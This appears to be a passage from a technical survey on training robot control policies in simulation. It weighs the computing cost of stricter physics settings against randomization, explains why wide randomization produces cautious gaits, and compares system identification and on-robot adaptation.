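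No published study seems to have run this whole experiment, though several have done parts of it. PolySim compared parameter randomization with training in several engines, but on only one motion and without refining the solver. The 2026 humanoid experiment included policies trained in Isaac Gym with three different defenses and tested in MuJoCo, but no undefended policies.

*Protective Policy Transfer* (2020) trained policies for simple simulated robots in DART and tested them in MuJoCo. Its baselines included policies trained with randomization. The tests also added delays, limited the motors' power and changed the robots' physical properties, so the results cannot show how much of any drop in performance came from switching physics engines.

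Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, came closer to isolating the effect of the simulator's physics. They designed a reward that made a simulated humanoid move more smoothly in MuJoCo, lowering its joint acceleration by 26 to 32 percent compared with three other training methods. The improvement disappeared in Isaac Lab. Even within MuJoCo, changing the timestep shifted the measured joint acceleration by a factor of nearly five, and the team concluded that numerical integration was a major reason for the failed transfer. The experiment compared reward designs, so it does not show whether randomized physics would have made the improvement carry over to Isaac Lab.

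## What the defenses cost in computing

Smaller timesteps and more solver iterations lengthen training because each simulated second takes longer to compute. Randomization barely changes that speed, but the policy needs more simulated experience to learn the task. Training in several engines also slows computation. In PolySim, each training iteration took 2.4 times as long with three engines as with Isaac Gym alone.

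Let $N$ be the number of actions the policy takes during training and $k$ the number of physics updates per action. Let $c_p$ be the computing time of one update, and $c_r$ the time per action for everything else, such as rendering camera images and improving the policy. Training then takes

$$T = N\,(k\,c_p + c_r).$$

Stricter physics raises $k$ or $c_p$, and randomization raises $N$. A team that adopts both multiplies the two costs.

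### A budget for stricter physics

Suppose a policy acts every 20 milliseconds and the physics timestep is 5 milliseconds, so each action spans four updates. Physics takes up 60 percent of the training time. To remove most of the integration error, the team shortens the timestep to 1 millisecond, which raises the count to 20 updates per action. Physics now takes five times as long and everything else takes as long as before, so training takes

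$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 = 3.4$$

times as long. In general, if physics has a share $\varphi$ of the training time and its cost rises by a factor $m$, the total rises by a factor of

$$1 + \varphi\,(m - 1).$$

Timings that isolate the effect of extra solver iterations are harder to find. *Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (Macklin, Storey and colleagues, 2019) gives one for a simulated chain of rigid bodies holding up a very heavy weight. Each frame took 4 milliseconds to compute with 100 iterations and 17 milliseconds with 500, so five times the iterations took 4.25 times as long. Computing contact and joint forces took up most of the work in that scene. A robot simulator that runs only four or ten iterations spends a larger share of each update on other work, so the same fivefold increase should slow it down less.

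The table shows how much longer training takes, depending on the share of training time spent on physics simulation. The 2-millisecond column matches the shorter of the two timesteps in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*.

| Physics share of training time | Timestep 5 → 2 ms | Timestep 5 → 1 ms | Five times the solver iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
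| 30% | 1.45 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 60% | 1.90 | 3.40 | 2.95 |
| 90% | 2.35 | 4.60 | 3.93 |

The timestep columns assume that every update takes the same amount of computation. If the solver stops once it has converged, short updates may take less, because contact forces change less from one update to the next and a warm start works better. *GS-Playground* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that warm starting typically cuts the iterations needed for stable stacks of objects from over 50 to fewer than 10.

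### How large the physics share is

The share of training time spent on physics varies with the task. In *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, training on most of the heavier tasks runs almost as fast as the simulation alone, so the share is close to 100 percent. In *nanoG1*, a small open-source project, a humanoid learned to walk in 58.9 seconds on one graphics processor, after 75 million actions with five physics updates each. The engine computes 8.5 million steps per second. If each step is one physics update, physics took about 44 seconds, or 75 percent of the total.

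Physics takes up a smaller share of computing time when the policy learns from camera images. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for humanoids doing household tasks, already uses the strict setting from the budget, with 20 physics updates per action, each covering 1 millisecond. A single simulated robot runs at 360 to 550 actions per second without rendering and 210 to 278 with three small camera images per action, so rendering takes up roughly half the time. A shorter timestep would therefore lengthen training by a smaller factor for this robot than for one that senses only its joints.

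Published speeds are a poor guide to how much a particular setting slows a simulation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, found that 19 of 47 papers using simulators on graphics processors did not state how many robots they simulated at once. Complete figures can also mislead. In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) timed the same humanoid on one graphics processor in two setups that differed in solver iterations, tasks and contact limits. The setup with ten iterations ran at about 395,000 actions per second and the one with three ran at 728,000, but the team warns against comparing them.

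A fairer comparison in the same work concerns which contacts the engine checks. Many setups save time by checking only the feet against the floor, which lets one leg pass through the other, an error that a policy could exploit. Checking the whole body reduced speed by less than 5 percent in MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, but made the simulation 5 to 9 times slower in the older MJX, which examines every pair of shapes at every update.

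### The extra experience that randomization requires

For OpenAI's robot hand, Andrychowicz and colleagues measured how much randomization added to the training time. Without any randomization, the policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn to rotate the block. With full randomization, it needed about 100 years to perform equally well in simulation:

| | Simulated experience | Training time |
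|---|---|---|
| No randomization | about 3 years | about 1.5 hours |
| Full randomization | about 100 years | about 50 hours |

Both columns rise by the same factor, 33, because the system produced about two years of experience per hour in both runs. The simulation used 6,144 processor cores, so the randomized run took about 300,000 core-hours and the unrandomized run took about 9,000.

The factor of 33 covers delays, motor play and sensor noise as well as mass and friction. The training curves give some idea of which ones matter, since training stayed slow without sensor noise but sped up without unmodeled effects such as delays and motor play. Each curve shows only one training run, although the team reports that results hardly varied between runs. The team attributes most of the training time to making the policy robust to different physical dynamics.

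Some of the extra time probably went into learning to recognize each simulator. Policies with and without memory learned equally fast and equally well without randomization, but the policy with memory did better when randomization was added. *Learning Dexterity* (Paino, Petron and colleagues, 2019) plots the training curves with and without randomization on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 years. On a linear scale, the unrandomized run would fill only the first 3 percent of the plot.

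More hardware shortens training but does not reduce the total computing required. With eight times the processors, the hand reached 20 rotations in a row about 5.5 times as fast, so it used about 45 percent more computing in total.

Training has since become much faster. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin et al., 2022) trained a four-legged robot in under four minutes on flat ground and in 20 minutes on uneven ground by simulating thousands of robots at once. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza et al., December 2025) reached similar times for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. It also simulated thousands of robots at once, using a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Training strongly randomized friction, mass, motor gains and action delay on a mix of flat and rough ground, with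 random pushes every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. The real robots then walked using the trained policies.

Part of the speed comes from the learning algorithms, which reuse old experience instead of discarding it after each policy update. PPO, the standard algorithm for this kind of training and the one used to train the hand, was much slower on the same tasks and did poorly with the frequent pushes.

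The fifteen-minute result shows that a team can now train walking with strong randomization in a practical amount of time. That is 200 times shorter than the hand's 50 hours, on far less hardware, but walking and turning a block are different tasks, so the ratio does not measure progress on either one. Seo and colleagues say that randomization makes experience less efficient, but they did not report how long the same humanoids take without it, so the result does not show how much computing it adds. The *nanoG1* humanoid learned in under a minute, but its description mentions no randomization, and its task and hardware were different.

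Stricter physics would also be practical for such a task. Seo's team found that slow simulation was often the bottleneck on uneven ground, which suggests that physics takes up a large share of the run time. If that share is between 60 and 90 percent, shortening the time step from 5 milliseconds to 1 would lengthen a 15-minute run to between 51 and 69 minutes. For the hand, the same fivefold increase in physics, at a 60 percent share, would lengthen the run from 50 hours to 170, about a week.

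### Many short updates with one solver pass each

So far the budget has treated timestep and solver iterations as separate expenses. Macklin and colleagues found that an engine can trade one for the other. If it can afford 100 solver passes per frame of animation, it can make them all within one long update, or divide the frame into 100 short updates with a single pass in each. The second arrangement was far more accurate for the chain with the heavy weight:

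| Updates per frame | Passes per update | Computing time per frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 ms | joints visibly pulled apart |
| 1 | 500 | 17 ms | chain still stretched |
| 100 | 1 | 6 ms | stiff and stable |

Splitting an update into shorter ones works because the distance that gravity moves a body in one update grows with the square of the timestep. In an update a hundred times shorter, gravity adds a ten-thousandth as much displacement for the solver to correct. In a more extreme test, with a weight 100,000 times as heavy as the links, the end of the chain was 322 meters out of place with 100 passes in one update and 3.2 meters with 100 short updates.

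The short updates took 50 percent more computing time than the single long update for the heavy chain, and 9 to 33 percent more in two tests with cloth. If physics made up 60 percent of training time and took 50 percent longer, training would take 1.3 times as long instead of 3.4 times.

Much of this saving comes from running collision detection only once per frame and reusing the contacts in every short update. The engine can therefore miss a fast limb's collision until the next frame. To make this less likely, it also prepares contacts for surfaces that are close but not touching. Short updates also push overlapping bodies apart faster, so Macklin's team had to limit the separation speed, much as PhysX's depenetration limit does. Damping forces improve less than positions do because their error shrinks only in proportion to the timestep.

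These measurements come from computer graphics and did not involve a learned policy. They show that shorter updates give more accuracy for the same amount of computation. That should leave less numerical error for a policy to exploit, but nobody seems to have tested this with one. Rapier already uses this approach by default, dividing each timestep into four substeps with one solver pass in each.

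Kučera and Zimmermann's Ostrich makes a few long updates and solves each one strictly, with 16 rounds of up to 16 passes. A 6-second drive took 60 updates, compared with 3,000 in MJX, and each iteration of improving the robot's commands took 0.55 seconds, compared with 116. Both times include computing gradients, which is especially slow in MJX, so the comparison overstates Ostrich's advantage for ordinary reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that a single update takes more computation in Ostrich than in simpler engines.

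### Strict settings for part of the training

A team can also keep coarse physics for most of the training and use strict settings for the rest. With a physics share of 60 percent and a strict timestep of 1 millisecond, the costs are:

| Arrangement | Total time relative to coarse training |
|---|---|
| Coarse training, strict test of the finished policy | about 1.05 |
| Strict physics for the last tenth of training | 1.24 |
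| Strict physics in 40 percent of episodes throughout | 1.96 |
| Strict physics throughout | 3.40 |

The first row assumes a test of 1,000 episodes of 20 seconds each, after a training run as long as *nanoG1*'s. All four figures are calculations. No published experiment seems to have compared how well these arrangements prevent exploitation.

Testing a policy under strict solver settings takes so little computing that there is hardly a reason to skip it, but it only detects a dependence on coarse physics. A team whose policy fails the test still needs the extra computing for better training. Coarse physics can also make training worse. Jia and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in Isaac Lab with either one or four physics updates per action. With one update, training ran faster but never reached a competitive reward. In their own engine, one update was enough to match the reward that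 Isaac Lab reached with four. How coarse the physics can be during training therefore depends on the solver. Each policy's reward was measured in the simulator it trained in, so the comparison does not show whether any policy relied on numerical error.

Switching to strict physics near the end of training would let the policy learn the basic movement with less computation and then adjust it. The closest thing to a measurement of this comes from the OpenAI hand project, though the change there was to the robot rather than to the accuracy of the physics. When training from scratch failed for a version of the hand with a locked wrist joint, Andrychowicz and colleagues took a policy trained with the free wrist and continued training it with the wrist locked. The resulting policy did well on the real hand, with a median of 28.5 rotations.

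A late switch may not help if the policy has built its whole gait around an exploit. By then it tries few new movements, so it may adjust the old gait instead of finding a better one. Another risk is that the policy forgets too much. In PolySim, training in one engine after another partly erased what the policy had learned earlier. A late switch could likewise remove useful skills along with the exploit.

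Mixing strict and coarse episodes throughout training avoids the switch, but a large share of the episodes must be strict. The exploit in the earlier example was worth using if it worked in more than 60 percent of simulators. If it works only under coarse physics, preventing it requires more than 40 percent of episodes to be strict and a policy that cannot tell the two kinds apart. For an exploit that yields a reward of 60 instead of 10, the strict share must exceed 90 percent. Training then takes almost 3.2 times as long, so mixing saves very little time compared with strict physics throughout.

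## Why wide randomization produces cautious behavior

Randomization takes computing time and can also reduce performance. A policy trained on surfaces from ice to rubber may cross rubber as cautiously as if it were ice. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, describe this as trading optimal performance for robustness. The tradeoff would exist even in a perfect simulator, because the policy lacks information about its surroundings.

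### A robot that has to stop within a meter

Suppose a robot has to brake to a standstill within 1 meter on a floor with friction coefficient $\mu$. Friction can slow it by at most $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s², so stopping from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$. With 1 meter available, the highest safe speed in meters per second is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2\mu g},$$

which is 3.96 at a friction of 0.8 and 1.98 at 0.2.

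Now let training draw the friction uniformly between 0.2 and 1.0. The reward equals the robot's speed if it stops in time and zero if it doesn't. A policy that cannot tell the floors apart has to choose one speed for all of them. It stops wherever $\mu$ is at least $v^2/(2g)$, so at speeds from 1.98 up to 4.43 its average reward is

$$v \cdot \frac{1 - v^2/(2g)}{0.8}.$$

The average reward peaks at 2.13, when the robot drives at $v = \sqrt{2g/3}$, or about 2.56 meters per second, and stops on 83 percent of the floors. A policy that knew the friction could drive at the limit on every floor and would average 3.36.

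On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the uninformed policy still drives at 2.56 meters per second and stops after 42 centimeters. That is more than a third slower than it could drive on this floor, because it has to allow for slipperier ones.

### Average return and the worst case

How cautious the policy becomes also depends on what training maximizes. For the same range of floors, the best choices are:

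| Training maximizes | Speed (m/s) | Floors where it stops | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 2.56 | 83% | 2.13 |
| Tenth percentile of reward | 2.34 | 90% | 2.11 |
| Worst-case reward | 1.98 | 100% | 1.98 |
| Average reward, friction known | 1.98 to 4.43 | 100% | 3.36 |

Extending the range down to a friction of 0.05 halves the worst-case speed to 0.99 meters per second. The speed that maximizes average reward stays at 2.56 meters per second, but the robot fails on 30 percent of floors instead of 17 percent. A robot trained for average reward will therefore fail on the most slippery floors when avoiding those failures would mean slowing down too much on the others.

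A penalty for failure makes training for average return produce more cautious behavior. If overshooting loses 2 points instead of earning zero, the best speed on the original range drops to 1.98, the same as in worst-case training. Rewards for walking often work this way, because a fall ends the episode and the robot loses the reward it could still have earned. A walking policy trained for average return can therefore be nearly as cautious as one trained for the worst case.

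Some methods deliberately seek the worst case by training an adversary to disturb the robot. Muratore and colleagues warn in their review that an unrestricted adversary can always create a situation where the policy cannot succeed. In the stopping example, the adversary would choose a frictionless floor, and the only safe speed would be zero. A related approach, *distributionally robust optimization*, limits the adversary to a set of plausible models, partly to avoid overly conservative policies.

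Worst-case training is the strictest defense against exploits because it scores a policy by its worst result in any simulator, so an exploit that fails badly in even one is useless. It also slows gaits that don't exploit the simulator.

### Range width in walking robots

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* compares three widths of randomization for its humanoid. The policies trained in Isaac Gym and then walked in MuJoCo with nominal parameters, at a commanded forward speed of 0.8 meters per second:

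| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link mass, relative to nominal | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Joint damping (N·m·s/rad) | 0–1.5 | 0–2.9 | 0–4.0 |
| Motor constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0–5 ms | 0–10 ms | 0–15 ms |
| Error in forward speed | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

Widening the reference ranges raised the error by about a third, which the paper attributes to conservative behavior. Narrowing them raised it by more than 70 percent, likely because the narrow ranges did not prepare the policy for the differences between Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. Results for sideways and turning commands differed little across the three settings.

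The error alone does not show whether the robot walked too slowly or too fast. Another test in the same paper suggests that it walked too slowly, since policies trained with the reference ranges averaged only 0.42 meters per second at the same command. That speed is 0.38 below the command, but the reported error is only 0.201, and a root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the average shortfall in the same run. The two figures must therefore come from different conditions, so the ranking of the three settings is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

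In the slower of these two tests, policies trained with random forces averaged 0.72 meters per second, and those trained with torques from a random neural network averaged 0.83. Both methods left half of the simulated robots undisturbed during training, which may have helped these policies keep their speed.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, found a more extreme case of caution. They trained TRON 1, a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kilograms, with two sets of ranges. The narrow set varied the load from −1 to 3 kilograms and friction from 0.4 to 1.2. The wide set went up to 20 kilograms and down to a friction of 0.05. They then tested the policies in MuJoCo, once with a 15-kilogram load and once with a friction of 0.25, alongside three other methods. The figures are averages over three training runs:

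| Training | Success with load | Speed error with load | Success at low friction | Speed error at low friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 1.29 m/s | 54% | 0.52 m/s |
| Wide ranges | 0% | not reported | 0% | not reported |
| Wide ranges, hidden conditions inferred | 70% | 0.44 m/s | 95% | 0.28 m/s |
| Load and friction estimated from data | 96% | 0.32 m/s | 0% | 1.07 m/s |
| Adapted to the test conditions | 97% | 0.24 m/s | 99% | 0.27 m/s |

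The wide-range policy scored zero without falling over. It sank into a deep crouch and walked on its knees, which kept its center of mass low and the robot stable across the whole range. The team counted this as failure because the task was to walk upright. The policy would have succeeded under a looser standard, so its score reflects its cautious gait more than its stability.

### Memory and inferred parameters

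The stopping robot loses speed because it doesn't know the friction. If it could measure it by braking briefly at the start, its average reward could rise from 2.13 to 3.36. The test would be worthwhile as long as the braking itself reduced the reward by less than 1.23.

A policy with memory can learn to make such inferences from its recent motion, as OpenAI's robot hand did with the size of its block. Dai's comparison included RMA (*rapid motor adaptation*), which uses recent sensor readings to infer a compact description of hidden conditions such as load and friction. With the wide ranges, RMA raised success from 0 to 70 percent under load and from 0 to 95 percent at low friction. The RMA policy was still somewhat cautious, using 134 watts of joint power under load, compared with 88 for the policy adapted to the test conditions.

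Some limits on what a policy can infer remain even with more memory. A foot that grips the floor shows only that the friction is high enough for the current step, so a robot may have to push harder to learn how much more is available. Memory can also help a policy recognize the simulators where an exploit works.

Another approach gives the policy a description of the dynamics directly. Peng, Coumans and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals*, used this approach to make the Laikago robot imitate a dog's movements. During training, an encoder network $E$ compressed the randomized parameters $\xi$ into a short code $z$, which the policy received along with its observations. On the real robot, where nobody knows the true parameters, the team searched for the code that gave the highest reward.

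They warned that such a policy can overfit to each setting of the parameters. If the stopping robot receives a friction of exactly 0.80, it drives at 3.96 meters per second, which leaves no margin. If the real friction is 0.75, it overshoots by about 7 centimeters. A policy that relies completely on the code leaves no margin on any training floor, so it can overshoot on a floor that the code describes slightly wrongly.

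The remedy was to limit how much the code could reveal. Training maximized

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(E(z \mid \xi)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the total reward. The second term grows as the distribution of codes for particular parameters moves away from one fixed bell curve, so the policy pays for every bit of information about its simulator. With a very large $\beta$, the code carries no information and the policy has to use one behavior everywhere. With $\beta$ near zero, it has free access to the parameters.

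In simulation, policies with the limit generally did better than those without it, both before and after the search for a code. This supports the warning about overfitting but does not measure overfitting directly. A stronger limit improved policies before adaptation but reduced how much they gained from it, so $\beta$ controls the tradeoff between robustness and adaptability.

On the real Laikago, the benefit of adaptation depended on the skill. Policies trained with ordinary randomization and no adaptation were good enough for stepping in place and sidestepping. They tended to fall when pacing and spinning, while the adapted policies performed these movements more consistently. Each result covers three policies with five episodes each. For an easy movement, a single cautious behavior may work almost as well as an adapted one.

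### Letting training choose the ranges

An engineer who sets ranges by hand has to guess how much variation the policy can handle. *Automatic domain randomization*, or ADR, widens the ranges during training. OpenAI introduced it in 2019 for a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. As Tiboni and colleagues describe it, ADR tests the policy at the edge of each parameter's range and uses the result to determine whether to move that edge. The original version spent half of the training time on these tests. Gradual widening gave better overall performance than training on a fixed range, probably because the policy met easier versions of the task first.

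Tiboni's own method, DORAEMON, reuses the episodes that training produces anyway. It looks for the most varied distribution of parameters $\nu$ at which the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{\nu} \; \mathcal{H}(\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{success}) \geq \alpha.$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the distribution is, and the user chooses the required success rate $\alpha$. The method predicts the success rate under a slightly wider distribution by giving more weight to past episodes whose parameters the new distribution would draw more often. It also limits how far the distribution can move in one update. If the prediction is too high and the actual success rate falls below $\alpha$, the method moves to a nearby distribution where the policy succeeds more often.

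In the reported experiments, DORAEMON needed less simulated experience than ADR and produced policies that worked over a wider range of dynamics. A policy trained with DORAEMON also pushed a box with a real seven-joint arm, without being given the box's weight, center of mass or friction.

The method prevents caution only if the definition of success includes the speed or agility that the engineer wants to keep. If success in the stopping example means only stopping in time, a robot that moves at half a meter per second succeeds on every floor in the original range, and nothing stops the range from widening. If success also requires a speed of at least 3 meters per second, the robot needs a friction of at least 0.46. With friction sampled uniformly up to 1.0 and a required success rate of 80 percent, the range would stop widening when its lower end reached about 0.32.

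The rule could also preserve an exploit. Suppose a gait gets its speed from an artifact that appears only on high-friction floors. Widening the friction range would lower the success rate, so the method would keep the range narrow or shift it toward the floors where the artifact works. The policy would then rarely train in the simulators that could have discouraged the exploit. Continued training near the edge of the range might still produce a gait that doesn't rely on the artifact, but a range that stops growing is worth investigating before anyone accepts it as the limit of what the robot can do.

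### Measuring the robot first

Measuring the real robot reduces the uncertainty that makes a policy cautious. If a test shows that the floor's friction coefficient is between 0.7 and 0.9, the stopping robot can drive at 3.71 meters per second and still stop in time anywhere in that range. If the coefficient is 0.8, that speed is only 6 percent below the fastest the robot could safely drive.

In this process, called *system identification*, engineers record the real machine's motion and adjust the simulator until it reproduces the recording. Dai's team cite 2025 work on legged robots by Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter as an example. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* recommends starting this way, then randomizing over the remaining uncertainty, and leaving the rest to adaptation on the robot. According to the paper, accurate masses and inertias are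 often the most effective first step for two-legged robots.

Relying on a wrong measurement is worse than training on a wide range. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, policies trained on estimated parameters succeeded 96 percent of the time under the heavy load but always failed at low friction, because the fitting procedure had estimated the friction at 0.89 when it was really 0.25. The same error would lead the stopping robot to drive at 4.18 meters per second and need almost 3.6 meters to stop.

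A moderate range around the measured values guards against such mistakes. Muratore's review describes a 2018 experiment by Lowrey and colleagues with a three-fingered manipulator. A policy trained on the identified model alone transferred to the real device, but policies trained on several models tolerated modeling errors better.

### Adding randomization late

A policy can also learn the desired movement first and train with more variation later. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this with one kind of variation on the Unitree G1 humanoid. Its walking policies imitate recorded human motion. An early version kept the ankles very stiff. This caused no problem on the simulator's flat floor, but it made the real robot stumble whenever a foot landed at an unexpected angle.

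The team added random bumps to the simulated floor so that the feet would land at many angles. To preserve the human style of walking, they introduced the bumps only after the midpoint of training for the first policy, which learns directly from the recordings, and kept them for the rest of the process.

HuMBLE's experiments do not compare early bumps with late ones, so they don't show whether the delay helped. Delay alone cannot change which behavior earns the most reward at the end. If the stopping robot trains on a friction of 0.8 at first and on the full range afterwards, the best final speed is still 2.56 meters per second. A late start can still help the policy find a good gait it would otherwise miss, or leave it with behaviors that later training doesn't fully remove. In HuMBLE, the reward for matching human motion also pulls the policy back toward the original style, which ordinary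 rewards for speed and balance would not do.

The habits that survive may include exploits, as with a late switch to strict physics.

### Adapting on the real robot

Adapting a policy on the robot lets it specialize in the conditions it actually meets. Peng and colleagues needed about 50 trials of 5 to 10 seconds, or at most about eight minutes of motion, to find a code for each of their dog-imitating policies.

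Dai's team changed the policy itself. They first trained it in simulation with the narrow ranges, together with a neural network that learned to predict the robot's next state. They then recorded about 30 minutes of motion under the new conditions, using 20 different policies, and adjusted the network to match the recordings. Finally, they continued training the policy with the adjusted network in place of the physics engine.

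On the real robot, the original policy failed all five trials with the 15-kilogram load and all five on an oiled plastic sheet. The adapted policies succeeded in four of five with the load and in all five on the oil. The team did not test a wide-range policy on the hardware, so these trials show that adaptation outperformed narrow randomization, but not whether it would outperform the cautious walking of a wide-range policy.

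A learned model is another simulator, and a policy can exploit its errors too. A model the team trained on data from a single policy predicted steady walking for a second policy that fell immediately in the physics simulator. Recording data from 20 varied policies made such errors less likely. The team also trained several prediction networks on top of a shared one and reduced the reward wherever their predictions disagreed, since disagreement indicates that the model has seen too little data.

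In a simulated low-friction test, the adapted policy succeeded in 77.6 percent of episodes without this penalty, 93.6 percent with a moderate one, and 60.4 percent with one ten times larger. The team concluded that the policy exploited poorly modeled regions when there was no penalty, and that a large penalty kept it from exploring enough to improve.

### Telling lost agility from a lost exploit

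When randomization lowers a policy's simulated score, the policy may have become too cautious, which is an unwanted side effect, or it may have stopped using an exploit, which is the purpose of the defense. The drop in score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

As in the refinement test, a policy trained under strict physics helps to separate them. Suppose a policy trained with fixed parameters scores 100 and a randomized policy scores 80, both at the nominal parameters. The engineer trains a third policy at those same fixed parameters under strict physics, then tests all three under both settings:

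| Policy | Score with ordinary physics | Score with strict physics |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters, ordinary physics | 100 | 70 |
| Randomized parameters, ordinary physics | 80 | 80 |
| Fixed parameters, strict physics | 88 | 88 |

The strict policy's score of 88 estimates what an agile policy can earn at these parameters without numerical error. Of the 20 points that randomization removed, about 12 had come from numerical error and 8 from real agility. If the strict policy had scored 99 instead, nearly the whole loss would have been due to caution.

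If the policy trained under strict settings never found the best gait, the estimate would overstate the exploit, so each row needs several training runs. For a suspected bug in the collision code, the comparison needs a repaired engine or a different engine without the bug.

Caution also shows in the robot's motion. A cautious policy leaves a safety margin, like the robot that stops after 42 centimeters when it has a meter, or the biped that walks in a crouch under any load. Engineers can estimate this margin by measuring how much of the available friction and motor torque the policy uses at its highest speed. They can also train a version of the randomized policy that receives the true parameters, using strict physics so that it cannot use them to find a numerical exploit. If the score rises to about 88, uncertainty about the parameters had lowered it.

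A useful last check is to run the fixed and randomized policies on the real robot and compare their speeds. If the fixed policy is also faster there, randomization has made the real robot slower. If the fixed policy is slower or falls, its advantage existed only in simulation, and either a simulator artifact or wrong parameters could explain it.
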